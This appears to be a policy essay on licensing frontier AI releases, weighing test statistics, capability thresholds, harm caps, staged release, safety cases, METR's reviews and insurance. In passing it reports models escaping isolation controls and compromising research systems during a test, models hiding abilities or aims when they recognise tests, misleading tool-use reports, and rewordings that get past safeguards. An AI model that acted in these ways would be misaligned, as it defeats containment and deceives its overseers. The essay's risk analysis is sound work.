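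To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations. They removed the old model's last answer, had the new model write another, and counted how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour occurred. After release they compared the forecasts with what happened. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low. By the score the researchers had chosen in advance, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

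This is the closest AI equivalent to comparing a launch analysis with flight data, and it is valuable because the forecasts can be publicly proved wrong. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour slightly rarer than that would happen almost 5,000 times a day.

### Tests that overlap and copies that fail together

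In the 3/n bound, n is the number of independent trials, and AI tests are often less independent than they look. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 scenarios and has a computer produce 10,000 small variations of each, for a total of ten million requests. If the model's failures depend on the scenario and hardly at all on the variation, the developer has effectively run 1,000 trials, and the bound is 3 × 10⁻³ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

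Failures in use can also happen together, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If a million copies of an AI agent read the same malicious web page, they may all do the same harmful thing within an hour. One such event every ten years averages about 274 failures a day, which is below the 300 a day that is still plausible after ten million tests without a failure. Like Ec, the average rate from a test doesn't show whether failures will happen one at a time or all at once.

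### Requests that the tests left out

A clean test record is evidence only about the kinds of use that the tests represent. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the developer never tested, such as long tasks with a new tool, the tests put no limit on how often those requests fail. In the worst case they all fail, and the overall failure rate is 1%, however many millions of other requests went well.

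Replaying real conversations reduces this problem. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors came from imperfect copies of the tools and other conditions the model works with. With perfect copies, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So people's requests did not change very much from one version of ChatGPT to the next. This is reassuring for routine updates, but it is weak evidence about a much more capable model that people start using for new purposes. The study also left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and companies that build the model into their own products.

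Another difficulty for regulators and other outsiders is that they rarely have access to private conversations. When OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, a modest loss of accuracy for an independent check.

### Attackers choose their requests

People seeking harmful answers can choose how they word a request, and the wording can greatly change their chance of getting one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at just under one in a million as originally worded and 19% with the most effective rewording. Testing only the original wording would take about 3 million harmless answers to rule out a rate of one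 in a million, and would still not measure the rate for other wordings.

An attacker who finds a wording that gets past a model's safeguards can reuse it and publish it. A failure that affects one random request in a billion can then quickly become common, even though the model hasn't changed. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt in this way. Developers can measure how much effort skilled testers need to break the safeguards. This measure is useful, but it can't be used in the 3/n formula because it isn't a failure rate.

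### Models that change after the test

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software. To be confident in the repaired version, the developer has to run it for a long time without failures. If a company updates its model every month and tests each version on ten million requests, the bound for the latest version is still 3 × 10⁻⁷. The company can add in the tests on earlier versions only if it can show that the changes didn't matter. The same applies when the model gets a new tool, since a mistake that was harmless in a chat window may be dangerous in a program that can send money.

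Use after release produces far more data than testing before it. At a billion requests a day, 30 days without an observed failure would lower the bound to 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per request, provided the company's monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only one in ten, the bound is ten times higher. The public also bears the risk while the company collects this evidence.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. If it does, even a very large number of tests without a failure may not show how it behaves in use.

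### Which harms testing can bound

Testing works best for harms that are frequent enough to appear in a sample, easy to recognise, and small enough that a few failures during a trial are tolerable. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Harm | Rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in an answer about a common medicine | 1 in 10,000 requests | 30,000 |
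| Disclosure of somebody's private data | 1 in 1 million requests | 3 million |
| Deletion of a user's files without permission | 1 in 10 million tasks | 30 million |
| Accident with 1,000 casualties | 1 in 10 million per year, for everything in service | 30 million years |

A developer could manage the first two, and perhaps the third if an automatic check can detect missing files. The last is infeasible by direct testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but also recognises how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability this way.

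Some harms don't fit the table. If a chatbot gradually makes a lonely user more dependent on it, there may be no single answer that a tester could mark as a failure. A test can measure how often a model gives working instructions for a weapon, but not how many people would be hurt, because that depends on who asks and what they do next. The measured rate can still replace an expert's guess for one step of a risk model, as long as the test requests resemble those a real attacker would make.

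Showing that a system breaks a limit is much easier than showing that it meets one. Suppose the limit is one failure in a billion requests, and a failure turns up in ten million random tests. A system exactly at the limit would have only a 1% chance of failing in that many tests. The developer has good reason to think that the system is over the limit, and needs no further tests to justify holding it back.

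## Deciding on a release without a trusted probability

A body that licensed AI releases would have to approve or refuse a model even if neither tests nor expert estimates could show that it met the risk limit. The body could base its decision on things that are easier to check than the probability of a disaster, such as what the model can do, how much harm it could cause if its safeguards failed, or a written safety argument that outsiders have examined.

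### Capability thresholds

OpenAI already ties its safeguards to capability thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with a "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, given the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

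To apply a threshold, a regulator needs only a test of the ability and a score that counts as crossing the threshold. But whoever chooses that score has to guess how many criminals there are, or the threshold won't correspond to any particular risk.

In the hospital example, 2% of attempts by 20 criminal groups succeed without AI, causing an average of two casualties a year. If a government lets a model add one casualty a year by making attacks more likely to succeed, the success rate is allowed to rise to 3%, and the threshold is the hacking ability that would produce that rise. With 40 groups, the rate is allowed to rise only to 2.5%, so the threshold has to be lower even though the model is the same. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to use risk limits to help set thresholds in roughly this way. OpenAI's framework gives a severity but no probability, so the company's leaders decide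 what "sufficiently" means.

A model can also cross a threshold while the risk stays low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research, but that the risk of catastrophe was low. Such a threshold can still be useful, because an early warning should come before the danger, but a regulator can't treat a crossed threshold as a measurement of risk.

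Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists how the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous report. OpenAI began rewriting its framework the same month, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). These changes may well be improvements, but a threshold doesn't bind a company that can change it as its models approach it. A licensing body would therefore have to set the thresholds itself and publish its reasons.

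### Capping the harm if the safeguards fail

The FAA's conditional limit assumes that a rocket has failed and caps the average number of casualties that follow. An AI version would assume that a model's safeguards have failed and that the model helps anyone who asks. The developer would then have to show that the harm would stay small, either because few people have access to the model or because the developer can withdraw it quickly.

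Suppose that a model is good at hacking, and that one user in 100,000 would use it to attack hospitals. Each attacker makes one attempt every ten days. The model adds four percentage points to the chance of success, and a successful attack causes 0.5 casualties on average. With a million users there are ten attackers, who make one attempt a day between them, so the added harm is

1 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 casualties a day

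The total depends on how long the attackers keep their access. The table compares four kinds of release with the FAA's conditional limit of 1 × 10⁻³.

| Release | Users | Days until the developer cuts off access | Added casualties if the safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers | 1,000 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| General, hosted | 1 million | 5 | 0.1 |
| General, hosted, slow response | 1 million | 50 | 1 |
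| Published weights | 1 million | 3,650 (ten years) | 73 |

Only the first release passes. The hosted general release would pass if the developer could detect the failure and cut off the attackers within 72 minutes. Releasing the weights can't pass this way, because the developer can't cut off access to them once they are published.

As with rockets, this test leaves out the least certain number, the chance that the safeguards fail, but it still depends on other uncertain numbers. The share of users who would attack a hospital is a guess. The share may be higher among 1,000 applicants for a hacking tool than in the general population, unless the vetting is good.

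The answer depends heavily on which failures the developer must assume. The FAA covers every reasonably foreseeable failure, and the theft of a valuable model is surely foreseeable. If thieves post the weights online, the harm could reach the last row of the table even if the developer has only 1,000 customers. Leaving theft out of the test would make hosted models look much safer than they are.

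### When no safeguard is reliable enough

Companies that bring capsules back from orbit complain that their vehicles fail the conditional limit however reliable they are. Some AI models would be in the same position. Suppose that a model could help its user make a pathogen that would cause a million casualties. Again one user in 100,000 would try, this time with a 1% chance of success. For 1,000 users, the expected harm if the safeguards fail is

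1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 casualties

which is 100,000 times the limit. Even a single user would give 0.1, and the developer can't solve the problem by withdrawing the model, because one set of answers may be enough.

A capsule has to come down somewhere, often after crossing land, but an AI developer can try to remove the dangerous knowledge from its model, for example by filtering the training data. If this works, a failure of the model's refusals does much less harm. Removing the knowledge doesn't help a company whose customers need the ability itself, perhaps to design vaccines.

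The FAA also accepts flight abort or demonstrated reliability in place of the conditional limit. The AI equivalent of an abort is shutting the model down, which can stop an agent that is slowly making its way through a network, but not a user who has already copied harmful instructions from the model. Demonstrating reliability would require far more failure-free use than any developer can show before release.

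The objection from reentry is correct about the arithmetic, and more so for AI than for capsules, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop the limit. A waiver can be sensible for a capsule that fails the test, because the capsule may endanger very few people. When a model fails the test by a factor of 100,000, the body has learned that many lives depend on safeguards whose failure rate nobody can measure. The body should be able to grant an exception, but only in writing, with reasons, and for a particular release. If it grants one for nearly every model, it should change the limit.

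### Safety margins

A *safety margin* is a gap left between the estimated risk and the limit in case the estimate is wrong. In the five-factor example, a company needed an estimate 13 times below the limit to be 95% confident of meeting it, and about 86 times below if the errors were correlated. Choosing a margin therefore requires knowing how wrong the estimate could be. If that is also a guess, the margin may be too small without anyone noticing.

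Margins are easier to justify for capabilities, because developers can measure how fast test scores rise. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 60, the developer tests every three months, and scores have never risen by more than ten points between tests. The developer should then have safeguards in place by a score of 50. A jump of 15 points could still take a model past 60 before the safeguards are in place, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in ability among the limitations of its risk assessment.

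Engineers also use non-numeric safety margins. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An AI developer could try to meet it with two safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a separate filter on its answers. A reviewer can check that both exist, but the second adds little protection if the same cleverly worded request gets past both.

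### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a model to a few people first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. The licensing body would have to define the stages, say which incidents stop the release, and require the developer to report them, even if nobody is hurt.

What a stage can show depends on how much larger the next one is. After n requests without a failure, a failure rate of up to 3/n is still plausible. If the next stage has g times as many requests, the number of failures to allow for is

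(3 / n) × (g × n) = 3g

A tenfold expansion could therefore lead to roughly 30 failures, and a hundredfold expansion to roughly 300, however long the first stage lasted. That may be acceptable if a failure means a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but if a failure could kill thousands, no practical expansion is small enough.

The stages also need to start before release. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the OpenAI models involved in the attack on Hugging Face were in an internal test with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

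OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out requirements for research, internal use and external release. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

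The 35 seconds is one of the few numbers in this area that a regulator could check, by running a drill. But it is counted from when somebody gives the order, so it leaves out the time taken to notice the problem. If 100,000 agents each take one action a second, they take 3.5 million actions in 35 seconds, and 360 million if nobody notices the problem for an hour. SpaceX took 15 minutes to report the Starship explosion, and misbehaviour by software can be much harder to notice than an explosion.

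### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then point to any step that doesn't hold, which is hard to do with a general assurance that a model is safe.

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that these documents cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. It treats full safety cases as a distant aim, because new abilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or reactors.

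Anthropic's August report has the form of a safety case. One part deals with *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It rests on eight claims, which in outline are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
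4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

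To compare such an argument with a limit, a reader has to turn the words into numbers. Suppose "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 2%, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means 60%. The chance that a model has this kind of misalignment and the safeguards wouldn't stop it is then 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. With 0.5% and 80%, it is 1 in 1,000. Such a model might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, so neither figure is the chance of a catastrophe. Two reasonable readings of the same words give results that differ eightfold, and with either result the argument still relies heavily on claim 1 to meet a limit.

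A model that can tell when it is being tested might hide both its abilities and its aims, which would undermine claims 1 and 3 together. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A more basic weakness of safety cases is that the company seeking approval usually writes the case and chooses the evidence. A reviewer who checks every step may also overlook a danger that the case leaves out.

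### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version, which contained examples left out of the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes and did not alter the conclusions.

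Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. Based on the withheld examples, they judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

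This last doubt matters most to anyone who wants to base a licence on such a report. Suppose a reader thinks beforehand that there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. If Anthropic's method would always report "low" when the risk is low, but would also do so 70% of the time when it is high, then after reading the report she should believe it is low with a probability of

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.85

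The report has raised her confidence by only five percentage points, even if its conclusion is correct.

METR's reason for agreeing, the model's limited ability, also gets weaker as models become more capable, and better safeguards would eventually have to replace it. A licence based on that reason should lapse when the developer trains a stronger model.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. It agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It accepted the conclusion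 because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

In another review of the same model, on sabotage, METR (2026) also gave some weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but it exists only because Anthropic had already released the model. A licensing body that has to decide beforehand can use such evidence only if it comes from an earlier stage of the same release.

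### Who checks

A company that reports a high risk may have to delay a valuable product, while one that reports too low a risk may lose nothing unless somebody finds the mistake. Even honest staff can stop looking for errors once the answer is convenient. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A launch company also gives its own final approval, but only after the FAA has examined its analysis.

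Outside reviewers have seen different amounts of evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and let METR interview staff. The misalignment review a year later used one document. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

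Giving METR better access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors. That is a fair concern, but readers have to take METR's word for how strong the evidence is. A government reviewer could look at the same material in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the government.

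Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because METR isn't independent of Anthropic. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges puts less weight on Anthropic's power to end the arrangement whenever it likes. Even so, Gyges rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to government supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank can't opt out of supervision.

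METR's criticisms of Anthropic count against the idea that METR will say whatever the company wants. The objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic can carry on even if METR calls its method inadequate. The FAA also works from the company's own analysis, but it has to accept the method before it will accept the application. An FAA reviewer who felt sure that a rocket was safe but found the analysis inadequate should send the analysis back. By that standard, Anthropic's misalignment argument wouldn't yet support a licence, even though METR thinks its conclusion is probably right.

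Assessing risk is easier for the FAA, whose specialists can compare a debris model with established physics and past accidents. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can confirm that a company did what it promised without learning whether that was enough.

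Reviewers could still make progress by applying one method to several companies. METR tried this in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use internally. Reviewers could also assess the same model independently and compare their answers, as the US test ranges did with launch scenarios. To prevent a developer from picking the most lenient reviewer, the licensing body could assign the reviewers itself and pay them from a fee charged to the developer.

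### Liability insurance

Launch companies have to insure against claims from third parties, and an AI licence could carry the same condition. The licensing body would need to set the amount of cover, and the developer would need to find an insurer willing to quote a price. A policy would guarantee some compensation for victims. The premium would also reflect the insurer's estimate of the risk, and the insurer would lose money if that estimate were too low. For a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, the insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected loss.

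Insurance works badly for the largest accidents. At $3 million per casualty, the figure in the launch example, an epidemic with 1.4 million deaths would cost $4.2 trillion, more than any insurer could pay. If the chance of such an epidemic is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $4.2 billion a year. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and it has little financial reason to prevent the rest of the loss. Victims would also have to show which company's model the attacker had used.

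Ziosi and colleagues leave insurance out of their study of ways to reduce risk because transferring a risk to somebody else doesn't in itself make harm less likely. Excluding it is a little strict, since an insurer can charge a developer less for having better safeguards. But the discount gives the developer no reason to prevent losses above the amount of cover, which are the losses that a limit on catastrophic risk is meant to address.

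### Proposals for a licence

The main proposals of late 2026 contain parts of a licensing system. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. It also supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. It wants public institutions to be able to evaluate models before deployment.

OpenAI's latest proposal comes closest to a licensing system. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI does not specify where the threshold should be or what would count as passing, the two things a licensing body would most need to know.

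A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress has leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, another federal proposal. He does not think it is clearly better than no law at all, because it would override so many state rules. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, objected that the government would have to meet an extremely high standard to block a model. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record.

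Calvin's objection is about the burden of proof, which is the main difference between a licence and most other regulation. Under a licence, the developer has to show that a release is safe enough, rather than the government having to prove that it is dangerous. Doubt counts against whichever side has to prove its case, and with evidence as weak as METR describes, that side will usually lose.

The best argument for a licence is that strangers bear the risk and shouldn't also have to prove that it exists. OpenAI argues that a company which holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and a licence would reduce that disadvantage. But Cotra's point about methods suggests that officials might approve or refuse models on little more than their own judgement. Small developers would find it harder than large ones to pay for safety cases and reviews. Delays would harm people whom a useful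 model could have helped, and no licence can recall weights that people have already downloaded. These objections are good reasons to license only the most capable models and to start with small releases, but weaker reasons to leave the decision to the developer, who has the same poor evidence and a commercial interest in releasing the model.

### A decision sheet for one release

Suppose a developer applies to release the hacking model from the earlier example, first to 1,000 vetted security specialists for 30 days and then to a million customers. The developer will host the model and keep the weights private. All the entries are invented.

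| Question | Entry | Number or argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed the capability threshold? | Yes. It solves 34 of 40 hacking puzzles, and the threshold is 30 | Number |
| Do the puzzles reflect real attacks? | Experts disagree | Argument |
| How often do the safeguards fail on ordinary requests? | At most once in a million, after 3 million tests without a failure | Number |
| How well do they resist determined attackers? | Skilled testers needed 200 hours to get past them | Number, but not a failure rate |
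| Harm if the safeguards fail, 1,000 users | 0.0001 casualties (limit 0.001) | Number, with guessed inputs |
| Harm if the safeguards fail, 1 million users | 0.1 casualties (limit 0.001) | Number, with guessed inputs |
| Harm if thieves publish the weights | 73 casualties (limit 0.001) | Number, with guessed inputs |
| How likely is theft? | The developer describes its security, and reviewers find no obvious gap | Argument |
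| How quickly can the developer cut off access? | Up to five days to notice a failure, then 35 seconds | Number, from drills |
| Could the model be hiding abilities or aims? | Reviewers think it unlikely, mainly because the model's other abilities are limited | Argument |
| Has the developer missed a way to cause harm? | Two teams searched separately and found the same list | Argument |
| Can victims claim compensation? | Yes, up to $500 million | Number |

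The body should refuse the general release for now, because the harm if the safeguards fail would be 100 times the limit. The developer can apply again when it can detect a failure and cut off access within 72 minutes, or when it has made the model less useful for attacks.

The release to 1,000 specialists is a closer decision. It passes the test for failed safeguards but not the one for theft. However, thieves could steal the weights even without a release, so refusing it would do little to reduce that risk. The body could allow the 30-day release as a written exception, on condition that the developer reports every incident, stops if anyone gets past the safeguards, and applies again before making the model more capable. To reduce the risk of theft, the body would need authority over models that developers keep for their own use, which a licence for releases alone would not give it.
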